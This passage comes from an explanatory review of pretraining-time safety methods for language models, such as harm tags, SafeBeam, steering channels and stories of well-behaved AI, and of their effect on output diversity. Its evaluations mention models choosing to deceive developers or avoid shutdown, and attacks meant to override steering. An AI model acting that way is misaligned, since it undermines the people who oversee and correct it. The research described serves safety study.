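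The researchers also tried KL-regularized reinforcement learning on the standard models but left it out because it did worse than their supervised methods. This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because it is hard to tune and other teams have used it successfully on much larger models. In the forum post, the researchers concede that tagged pretraining would probably need more feedback than reinforcement learning to produce a usable assistant. They suggest using tagged pretraining first, so that the model needs less reinforcement learning afterwards.

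### PaLM 2 and other forms of tagging

Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, a language model it announced in 2023. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results with tags on only a fraction of the pretraining data, but they don't say how large the fraction was or how much toxicity fell. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of training text, reports that Google used Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, to identify toxic text, but that Google's account of the PaLM 2 data doesn't describe the control tokens in enough detail for others to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 therefore suggests that tagging is practical for a large developer, but these accounts don't establish how much control the tokens gave.

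Tagging only a fraction of the data is appealing because developers have less text to score. If they choose the fraction at random, the good tag still marks the same kind of text, so the cap on undetected harms doesn't change. But the model sees fewer examples of the tag, so it may learn less accurately what text should follow it.

Feedback can also take forms other than two special tokens. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) adds either a toxicity score or a plain-language instruction to the training text. It also tests filtering out samples with toxicity scores above 0.5, which requires replacing only 4.14% of the data. Korbak and colleagues put the good tag on only 5% of sentences. They used a different scorer and much shorter samples, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the contrast shows how much the meaning of "good" depends on the threshold. *Introspective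 X Training* (2026) uses five quality labels from low to high or a written critique of the whole document. The labels are ordinary words, so the model's vocabulary doesn't change, but users could presumably type them too.

Some useful labels don't require a scorer. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained a model on text labelled with its source, much as CTRL had done. It then repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test with the address of English Wikipedia in front of each sample. The address made a standard model less toxic, even without training on such labels, but it reduced toxicity more in the model trained with them. This suggests that labelling the training text can make the same few words affect a model's output more strongly than they would as an ordinary prompt.

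## Do harm tags hold up in larger models and after further training?

The first feedback tags made a model with 124 million parameters much less toxic. Later experiments used models with billions of parameters and also tested whether the benefit survives further training. On the evidence so far, it mostly does. But researchers combined the tags with rewritten training text and an unusual way of generating replies, and the tags account for only part of the benefit.

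### A tag for unsafe text only

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web pages, code and mathematics. Two classifiers scored the web text from 0 (safe) to 5. When the classifiers disagreed, the researchers used the higher score because they cared more about catching unsafe text than avoiding false alarms.

Their method tags only unsafe text. A single token meaning "potentially unsafe content" takes up about 5% of positions in that text, chosen at random. The researchers also tried 3% and 10%, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

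If every position in an unsafe text has a 5% chance of holding the tag, a perfect predictor would give the tag this probability:

p(tag next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(unsafe | text so far).

The probability the model gives the tag can therefore be used to detect harmful text. A probability of 0.5% amounts to an estimate that the text is 10% likely to be unsafe.

The absence of a tag is also evidence, though weak, that the text is safe. Each untagged token multiplies the odds that the text is unsafe by 0.95, so ten untagged tokens multiply them by about 0.6. A plainly harmful sentence could easily outweigh that, so blocking the tag during sampling probably wouldn't stop a model that had already started writing such a sentence.

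### Searching for a reply with SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues used the detector in a procedure called SafeBeam, which builds several partial replies in parallel. At each step, it extends every partial reply with the most likely next tokens, then computes the probability that the tag comes next. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most probable of the rest. At the end, it returns the most probable reply.

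Suppose the model gives four candidates probabilities of 30%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and the probabilities that the tag follows them are 4%, 3%, 0.2% and 0.3%, respectively. SafeBeam drops the first two, even though the model was most likely to write them.

SafeBeam doesn't define a useful base distribution because it searches for a reply instead of sampling one, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. That reply gets all the probability, which leaves a quantilizer no other replies to choose from and makes the KL divergence infinite for any model that ever writes anything else.

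SafeBeam also doesn't apply a fixed standard of safety. It drops half of the candidates even when all of them are harmless, as with a request for a cake recipe, and keeps half even when every likely continuation is harmful, as with some requests for abuse. It therefore has no label G whose pass rate could cap other harms at 1/P(G). Developers who want such a cap could sample whole replies in the ordinary way and discard any in which the tag's probability goes above a set threshold. Or they could use the tagged model without SafeBeam.

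### Attack success before and after fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues first tested raw pretrained models by having them complete the beginnings of harmful texts. The attack success rate was 44% with standard pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining, their name for the combined use of tags and altered text.

They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that included refusals and tested them on harmful requests from four standard collections. Attack success was near zero for every model, so these scores alone would give a developer no reason to use tags.

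The difference reappeared after another round of fine-tuning, this time on school mathematics problems with nothing harmful in them. Attack success rose to 38.8% for the model with standard pretraining, against about 8.4% for the safety-pretrained one. (The paper also says that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled in this step, which would put its starting point around 10% and not near zero.)

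A supervised fine-tuned checkpoint can have very low base harm and lose that advantage through training unrelated to safety. This is a serious weakness in the usual choice of base distribution, because developers rarely stop training at that checkpoint. However, the maths training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. KL-regularized reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point, so it might do less damage.

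### How much did the tags contribute?

Most of the paper's comparisons change several things at once. An ablation that altered the pretraining text step by step gives a better idea of what each part did. All the rates below were measured after the maths fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
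| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus tags | About 8% |

For the rewritten text, a language model turned pages with scores of 1 to 3 into explanations of the same subject. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines. The moral education texts are those dialogues rewritten as articles.

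These changes to the text roughly halved attack success without any tags. Adding tags then cut it by a further factor of about 2.4, but that step probably also included SafeBeam, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of tags on a model that samples normally. The tags' share of the total reduction might also have been different if the researchers had added them first.

Surprisingly, removing all the unsafe text (second row) made the model comply with more harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Filtering did reduce toxicity in the 2023 tagging experiments, but those mostly measured what a model writes unprompted. A model trained only on pleasant, cooperative text may rarely produce toxic text unprompted and still comply with harmful requests.

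The researchers also compared tags added during pretraining with tags added only during fine-tuning. After the maths training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time with early tags and about 30% with late ones. They conclude that late tags don't remove what a model learned in pretraining. This may be right, but the model with late tags had standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten text and refusals. It is fairer to compare each model with its own starting point. Late tags lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and early tags from 20.0% to about 8%. Early tags still do better, but by much less than a factor of four.

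### When to start tagging

Sam and colleagues studied when to introduce the tags, rewritten text and refusals, using four models of the same size, each trained on 600 billion tokens. One model saw this material from the start, one after 20% of training, one after 60%, and one never. Each model saw only safe text until the material was introduced, so the fourth saw only safe text throughout.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
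|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimized attack text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

In the last row, an algorithm searched for a string of characters that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure".

SafeBeam depends on the model connecting the tag with harmful text, and an early start gives the model more training on that connection. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity also separated safe from unsafe text best when tagging began at the start of training. The reason ordinary sampling does better with a later start is less clear. The researchers guess that safety training works better once a model has a stable grasp of language, but they haven't tested this. Models that started later were also trained on fewer tags and refusals overall, although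 safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of this data.

In the 2023 experiments, a late start was always worse. The two results are compatible, since the 2023 models that started late had already learned from ordinary web text, including its harmful parts, while those of Sam and colleagues had seen only safe text. A late start seems to be fine if the model hasn't already learned harmful behavior.

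The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four raw models under ordinary sampling. This result agrees with the ablation, though the same group ran both studies on much the same data.

The results with ordinary sampling are the relevant ones for a base distribution, and they favour some clean pretraining before the tags begin. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. Each pretraining run took 32 high-end processors about a week, and the reported error ranges for attack success seem to come from sampling one model's answers five times, not from training it five times. As in the 2023 experiments, the models also chose each token from only the ten most likely, which can hide rare harmful replies.

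### A channel that text can't overwrite

A tag is part of the same token sequence as the rest of the text, so later text can outweigh it, just as it can outweigh a prompt. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by changing the network. They start from the mixture account of prompting, in which the model infers the kind of document from the text, so whoever writes the text controls that inference. If developers supply the kind of document, f, separately, the model no longer has to infer it and predicts p(next token | text, f).

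In their model, an encoder processes a list of features that the next segment of text should have, and a decoder writes the segment using the encoder's output and the text so far. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so nothing in the text can change the encoder's output for a given list.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic or style. The researchers started with 65,536 features of a small Google model, discarded the unclear ones and grouped the rest into 844 units. They then labelled each segment of about 256 tokens with up to 48 units that were present and up to 48 that were absent. Because this vocabulary is so broad, developers may be able to describe a new harm with existing units instead of training again with a new tag.

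A model can ignore such labels if the preceding text already makes the next segment easy to predict. So the researchers attached a segment from elsewhere in the data at 15% of the boundaries between segments, where the preceding text then did little to predict what followed and the model had to use the labels. When the model generates text, it predicts the features of the next segment itself, and developers blend in the ones they want.

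They tested a 3-billion-parameter version by steering its replies towards 50 concepts, including one about electrical circuits. An attacker then added text to each request to try to remove the concept from the reply. One attacker was a language model that proposed and refined wordings, and another was trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison model, Pythia, is about the same size and was further trained on the same steered conversations, but it was steered through the prompt.

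| How the model received the concept | Concept score kept after proposed wordings | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Channel, features taken from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Channel, features taken from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Instruction in Pythia's prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Feature list in Pythia's prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Ordinary prompting did much worse. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a more capable model with no special training for this kind of steering, kept only 26% of its concept score after the proposed wordings.

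Attackers with access to the model's parameters could also add arbitrary vectors in place of words. Under this attack, the channel kept 81% of its score, compared with 33% to 42% for the two Pythia versions. But an attack that wrote directly into the model's inner layers removed most of the steering.

This is good evidence that a separate channel is harder to override than a prompt. It isn't yet evidence of low harm, because Castillo and colleagues measured whether a wanted topic stayed in the reply, while a safety measure has to keep unwanted content out. The decoder also still receives the user's text and can infer from it anything the features don't specify. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might be able to manipulate the features, since the model predicts some of them from that text.

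Labelling took only 5% to 10% of the compute budget because the model went over the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. If all the text had been new, labelling would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining itself. The researchers blame the repetition for the model's slightly lower benchmark scores, such as 35.0% on a broad knowledge test where Pythia scored 38.6%. Steering also affected fluency, with replies averaging 0.97 out of 2 at the setting that expressed the concepts most strongly.

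Unlike SafeBeam, this model gives a probability to every possible reply once developers have fixed the features, so a soft optimizer could use it directly as a base distribution.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Without tagging any training data, developers can also change how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from training on text about AI systems that misbehave. This is a more ordinary form of the earlier worry that some prompts lead a model to imitate an AI author. The researchers tried to make that author better behaved rather than less likely.

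Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. For another, they added documents in which the AI acts badly, and for a third, they removed most discussion of AI from the training text.

Each test question described a situation and offered the model two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but had not been written for the second set.

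| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit lasted through supervised fine-tuning and then training on preferences between answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

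The documents also worked when added late in pretraining. In one comparison after further training, the rate was 13.2% with the documents present throughout pretraining and 15.2% with them only in the last 1%. Developers could therefore add them to an existing model with little additional pretraining. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

These percentages aren't comparable with attack success rates. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect confusion rather than a preference for power. Picking the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. Tice and colleagues concede that their tests are simple and that their models are too weak for realistic ones. They also found that the added documents didn't protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning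 on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

Removing discussion of AI helped in this study, whereas removing harmful material in general backfired for Maini and colleagues. The two studies also measured different behaviour. In both, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

### Judging and rewriting text during pretraining

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, add reward to pretraining. Their method, self-improving pretraining, divides each document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. A fully trained model can rewrite those 128 tokens to make them safer. It leaves the opening unchanged, so the model being pretrained still learns how to continue from unsafe text. A judge then compares candidate versions of the 128 tokens, which can include the original, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts,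 and training favours the best.

In a test with 1.4-billion-parameter models, using the new method to continue training an existing model raised its average score on five safety tests from 76.9 to 91.1. Models trained from scratch scored 85.2 with ordinary pretraining and 97.5 with the new method.

Ordinary next-token training from scratch on the rewritten text already scored 96.7 for safety, so the judge added less than a point. The judge mainly improved quality. After safe openings, the model trained only on rewrites beat a standard reference model in 1.6% of comparisons, while the version trained with the judge won 32.4%.

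The safety scores need to be read alongside quality. The ordinary model trained from scratch scored higher on safety than the reference model (85.2 against 76.9) but won only 1.3% of quality comparisons, so it may have seemed safe mainly because it wrote so badly. In another test, the researchers continued training a model on single samples of its own writing with no judge, and it began producing meaningless but harmless strings of words and symbols.

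As a source of base distributions, the method has a drawback that tags don't. The reward shapes the model before any soft optimizer starts, so the base distribution may contain the judge's mistakes, and no 1/P(G) cap limits how much training can amplify them. The tests might miss these mistakes because the model that graded safety used the same instructions as the judge in training.

### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

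The models in these studies are all far smaller than leading commercial models. Those with harm tags had 1.7 billion parameters, and the one with a separate channel had 3 billion. The 6.9-billion-parameter models had no tags, and Tice and colleagues describe even those as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest models in production. Reflection AI filtered the pretraining text for a much larger model, with about 501 billion parameters. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and unneeded personal data, and says that later filters will target individual harms. Filtering removes text rather than labelling it, so this doesn't show how well tags would work at that size.

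Harm tags could hold up better or worse in larger models. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that behaviors learned in pretraining become harder to change as models grow, which would make good behaviors last longer too. But large models now go through long reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use, which neither the harm-tag studies nor Tice and colleagues included. Agents also read far more text in a single task than the short prompts in these tests contain, which makes it more likely that something they read will outweigh a tag.

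The scorer may be the harder problem. Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter language model and a smaller classifier to identify unsafe text, and much of the text flagged was openly offensive or dangerous. A frontier model could do harm that such a scorer would miss, for example by planting a subtle flaw in a program. Sam and colleagues say their own approach would probably need more work to handle biological weapons, cyberattacks or the reliability of agents.

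## Which option keeps more of the pretrained model's range?

A raw pretrained model can usually produce a wider range of answers than a checkpoint fine-tuned from it, but it isn't always the better starting point, because fine-tuning makes the standard good answer much more likely. Fine-tuning tends to lose unusual good answers, and the number lost seems to depend on the demonstrations. Prompts and tags also make some good text rarer, though researchers have measured those losses less thoroughly.

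### Counting successes in repeated samples

The simplest measure of coverage is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is good. If each sample is good with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model gives the correct answer with probability 1/100, a hundred samples will include it with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the probability is 1/10,000, a hundred samples will include it only about 1% of the time, and it takes about 6,900 samples to have an even chance of seeing it. The difference also matters for training. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt contributes nothing to this kind of reinforcement learning when every sampled reply earns zero reward.

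Average benchmark accuracy doesn't measure coverage because it allows only one attempt per question. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50%, and so does a model that solves every question half the time. With ten attempts at each question, the first model still solves 50% and the second solves 99.9%.

Pass@100 and single-attempt accuracy can move in opposite directions. A self-supervised fine-tuning method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) raised pass@100 by 7.9 to 12.3 points over the base model on three programming benchmarks, but single-attempt accuracy tended to fall. On one benchmark, it fell by 4.6 to 7.4 points, depending on the settings.

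### Variety and the distance from a good target

Pass@k requires a way to check answers, so for stories or advice, researchers often measure variety instead, using entropy or the number of distinct outputs. Counting different wordings can be misleading. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that after training, a model's stories became more varied in wording (a score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more similar in meaning (the average difference between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20). Variety also isn't the same as coverage, since a model that writes random nonsense has high entropy but no good answers.

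A third measure compares the base distribution P with a good target distribution T. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile as

Cov_N(T ‖ P) = the probability, for an output y drawn from T, that T(y)/P(y) ≥ N.

The profile at N is the share of the target's outputs that the base produces at least N times less often than the target does, so lower is better. If the target always writes the excellent reply in the cleaning-products case, the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50 for Base A and 1/0.0001 = 10,000 for Base B. At N = 1,000, the profile is therefore 0 for A and 1 for B. These ratios equal the quantilizer's factors 1/q.

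Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work. KL divergence is a poorer guide because it is an average, which can hide or exaggerate what happens to rare outputs. If the target produces some reply once in a million times and the base never does, the KL divergence from target to base is infinite, although losing that reply would barely affect sampling. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. But nobody knows the exact probabilities of a real target, so researchers usually use pass@k instead.

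### What supervised fine-tuning removes

Many studies of diversity compare a raw model only with the finished product, which has usually had preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) or reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning. An influential 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues compared two of the later stages and found, according to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback were less diverse than supervised fine-tuned ones. This result favors the fine-tuned checkpoint over the later one, but it doesn't show how much of the pretrained model's range fine-tuning had already removed.

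Karouzos and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages using Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after each one. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the raw model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
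|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Two other models wrote the demonstrations for the Think version, which reasons at length before answering. The Instruct version learned from a broader set of sources and kept more diversity after fine-tuning. This suggests that more varied demonstrations can limit the loss of diversity. However, Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

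Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which an optimizer doesn't need. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. On grade-school maths problems, the raw model was right on 56% of single attempts and the finished Think model on 93%, but with 16 attempts every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems. A soft optimizer could therefore find a correct answer with either model, but would need less optimization pressure with the Think model. The experiment used sampling settings that favour likely tokens, so it is weak evidence about the rarest answers.

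In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) used tasks where the ideal distribution is known, so a loss of variety can't be explained as the removal of errors. In a game of hide-and-seek, a model chooses a hiding place and an opponent who knows its probabilities searches the most likely one. A player who chooses at random wins about 86% of the time. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 won 75.5% of the time. A supervised fine-tuned version won 53.1%, and a version that also had preference training and reinforcement learning won 33.2%.

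Hide-and-seek is a stricter test than most optimization requires, because an optimizer can still easily find a good answer that the model produces somewhat too rarely. In West and Potts's small poetry contest, people judged the raw model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. The contest compared the raw model only with fully trained models, so it doesn't show the effect of supervised fine-tuning alone.

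Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, isolated the effect of supervised fine-tuning on range by training models with up to 2.5 billion parameters. They had another model label the models' stories by features such as genre, location and main character, then measured the entropy of the labels. For the largest model, average entropy fell from 8.56 to 6.88 after supervised fine-tuning. In a further experiment, models fine-tuned on stories covering more topics wrote a wider range of stories.

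The problem may get worse with scale. Springer and colleagues found that, among the publicly released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, diversity increased with size in the raw models but mostly decreased with size in the finished ones. This may be because larger models fit their fine-tuning data more closely. But the finished Llama models also had preference training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

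Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that fine-tuning narrowed the output of a range of models, including three that had only been pretrained. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the demonstrations and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining.

### Fine-tuning that keeps more coverage

Developers can preserve more of a model's range when they fine-tune it. Malladi and colleagues compare the model's loss on each demonstration with its loss before fine-tuning, and skip the demonstrations that have already improved the most. Training then concentrates on answers the model still rarely gives. With Olmo 3, this raised pass@16 by up to 16.8 points on programming and 3.1 on mathematics compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On one programming benchmark, pass@16 rose by 4.1 points but single-attempt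 accuracy fell by 1.7. Reinforcement learning from these checkpoints produced single-attempt accuracy up to 3.9 points higher.

Their theoretical analysis targets the original model conditioned on giving a rewarded answer, which is the distribution with the 1/P(G) cap. In the idealized version of the method, training on an answer stops once it is β times as likely as it was at the start (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). This brings fine-tuning closer to conditioning, though the cap isn't strict, because training on one answer can also make others more likely. The results suggest that some of the narrowness of ordinary checkpoints comes from the training loss, not just the demonstrations.

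To preserve range, Springer and colleagues tag pretraining text with its topic, location, people and similar features. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer given a set of tags, with no loss on the tags themselves. To answer a question, the model first writes some tags and then a reply that fits them, so its choice of subject should stay close to what it learned in pretraining.

With this method, the entropy of the stories was 8.30, compared with 8.56 for the raw model and 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 62.3% with the labels and 62.4% without, so developers couldn't have detected the difference in range from those benchmarks. The labels describe subject matter instead of harm, and the researchers didn't test safety. Still, the result suggests that developers could combine tagged pretraining with supervised fine-tuning and keep much of the raw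 model's variety.

### What a prompt leaves out

A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so a different prompt can still recover the full range. But an optimizer that uses the prompted model as its base distribution is limited to what remains likely after that prompt. A long prompt conditions on style and subject as well as on safety. For example, the fourteen polite conversations in the HHH prompt shift the model toward authors who write courteous paragraphs, which might make a terse emergency notice much rarer.

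Suppose 2% of a raw model's replies are excellent, half of them courteous explanations and half terse notices. If a prompt makes the explanations three times as likely and the notices a hundred times less likely, total coverage rises to about 3%. But on a question that needs a terse notice, coverage falls from 1% to 0.01%. An average over many questions could easily hide this drop.

A prompt can reduce variety without removing much harm. In *UniDetox* (2025), a safety prompt made the raw model OPT-6.7B only slightly less toxic and didn't work on two other raw models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, while the text's variety fell significantly. Other prompts may do better, but developers can't assume that prompting preserves coverage just because it involves no training.

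Some prompts ask for variety directly. In Verbalized Sampling, a user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this method as a remedy for typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Training on those raters' preferences makes models less varied.

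In the independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), Verbalized Sampling worked about as well as simply asking for many answers. With up to 100 answers per question, one version of Verbalized Sampling scored 93.8% for coverage on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 92.4% for a plain request. On GPT-4o, the plain request scored higher, at 92.8% to 87.2%. Springer and colleagues also found that asking post-trained models for several stories at once increased variety, but not to the level of the pretrained models.

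Verbalized Sampling poses a further problem for a soft optimizer, because the probabilities the model writes needn't match how often it would give each answer. The whole procedure defines a base distribution, but its harm and coverage could be very different from those of ordinary sampling from the model.

### Benign text that a harm label rejects

Conditional training made the 2023 models' choice of words less varied, and some of that loss was presumably intended. The loss is harder to justify when the scorer mistakes benign text for harmful text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that methods for reducing toxicity made models worse at handling African-American English and text that mentions minority groups, because the methods exploited spurious correlations in the toxicity data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language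 Models* (2021) also found that a toxicity classifier's biases carried over to the language model, and that automatic scores differed from people's judgements.

Suppose someone asks which health checks are recommended for a minority group, and the base distribution gives 10% of its probability to specific, useful answers and 90% to vague ones. A very strict good tag might pass 5% of the vague answers but only 1% of the specific ones, because the specific ones name the group. Conditioning on that tag lowers the specific answers' share to 2.2%. A label that rejects only text scored as clearly unsafe might pass 99% of the vague answers and 80% of the specific ones, which lowers the share to 8.2%.

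The threshold therefore matters a lot. Since P(G) is at most 1, the formula for conditioning implies

P_G(x) = P(x)·g(x)/P(G) ≥ P(x)·g(x).

An answer that passes 80% of the time can lose at most a fifth of its probability, regardless of how other answers are labelled, while one that passes 1% of the time can lose up to 99%. This favours tags that mark only unsafe text over tags that mark only the safest text, provided the scorer doesn't confidently reject the answers developers want.

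Both studies of this bias date from 2021, and a modern language model may judge words in context better than the classifiers they used. Supervised fine-tuning can also remove minority perspectives. Olmo's Think version lost 78% of its diversity on a set of questions about contested values, although Karouzos and colleagues couldn't determine which perspectives had disappeared.

### Tagging harmful text or deleting it

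Deleting harmful text from the pretraining data, instead of tagging it, may leave a model that handles such text badly, as the earlier results on safe-only pretraining suggested. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity.

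The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from a collection called ToxiGen.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Training on the toxic text made every treated model less toxic, although it made the untreated model more toxic. Li and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to more toxic text forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which later methods can suppress. Simple classifiers did detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan. The steered models became more toxic again when more than about 10% of the training text came from 4chan.

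So harmful pretraining text seems to be a disadvantage if developers use the model as it is, but an advantage if they condition it. The advantage was small for supervised fine-tuning. The experiment supports the idea behind tagging, that a model can learn from harmful text without imitating it, but Li and colleagues didn't tag the 4chan text. They also tested small models and relied on an automatic toxicity scorer, so the 10% figure may not apply elsewhere.

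### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to measure both harm and coverage for all three options on one model. Li and colleagues come closest, comparing prompting and supervised fine-tuning with the two kinds of toxicity label from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. On ToxiGen, the labelled models had the lowest toxicity, at 19.0 and 22.0, compared with 32.1 for prompting and 39.3 for fine-tuning. On a second set of prompts, fine-tuning scored lowest at 28.0, followed by the labelled models at 28.3 and 30.1 and prompting at 31.0. The fine-tuning used general instruction data, so a checkpoint trained on demonstrations of safe answers might have done better.

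The only check on ability in this comparison was the average loss on ordinary web text, which was 2.60 for the untreated model, 2.62 with the prompt, 2.68 after fine-tuning, and 2.71 and 2.73 with the labels. Average loss is a poor measure of coverage. A loss 0.11 higher per token makes a typical 100-token passage about 60,000 times less likely, but the model may still express the same content in other words just as often. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in their graph experiments, where KL divergence grew with text length while coverage stayed about the same.

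Klypa and Cherednichenko included harmful requests in their diversity tests because a model with a broader range of answers might also give more unsafe ones. But they compared fine-tuning methods, so their study doesn't cover tags.

A direct test would need two pretraining runs on the same text, one with feedback tags and one without. Researchers would sample from the tagged model with the good tag in place, from the untagged model with a carefully written prompt, and from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of the untagged model. To make the comparison fair, they could base the prompt, the fine-tuning demonstrations and the tag scorer's instructions on the same safety policy. Someone who had no part in the scoring would then grade the answers, because using the same scorer for training and testing could hide its mistakes.

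The questions should include some where good and harmful answers are close together, as with the cleaning products, and some in minority dialects. For each question, the researchers would report the harm rate, pass@k for several values of k and the ratio of harm to coverage. They would also need many samples, drawn without excluding unlikely tokens, because rare excellent answers are as hard to measure as rare harms.

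## What happens when an optimizer is run on a conditioned model?

Prompts and tags lower the harm a model does when people sample from it directly. A soft optimizer also favours high-scoring outputs, and the conditioning matters less as the optimization gets stronger. How quickly the protection disappears depends a lot on errors in the reward, as well as on the choice of base distribution.

### Where the prompt or tag goes

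In ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the policy and the reference model read the same text. If h is the user's message plus the reply so far, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty on the next token y as roughly

β·[log π(y|h) − log π₀(y|h)].

To use a conditioned base, developers put the prompt or good tag c in front of the text the reference model reads:

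β·[log π(y|h) − log π₀(y|c, h)].

If the policy runs without the condition c, training pushes it to behave as if c were there, so nobody has to supply c afterwards. This is a small change to standard practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reference as a fixed model, usually the instruction-tuned one but sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty with no reward, so the best policy is the conditioned base itself. The model being trained writes a reply without the prompt. A teacher, by default a frozen model, then reads the prompt and that reply and gives its own probabilities for each token. On a test of classifying hateful and offensive posts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 30.7% without a prompt, 69.5% with an optimized safety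 prompt, and 83.1% after this training with the prompt removed. A perfect copy of the prompted model would only have matched its score, so the training did more than move the prompt's effect into the weights. The test measures how well a model recognizes abuse, so it doesn't show how often the model writes it.

Ye and colleagues compute the divergence over only the trained model's most likely tokens. *When Context Returns* (2026), which studies the same kind of training, keeps 256 tokens at each step so that very unlikely ones can't distort the result. Dropping unlikely tokens is sensible for accuracy on ordinary tasks, but it can leave a change in the probability of a rare harmful token out of the penalty.

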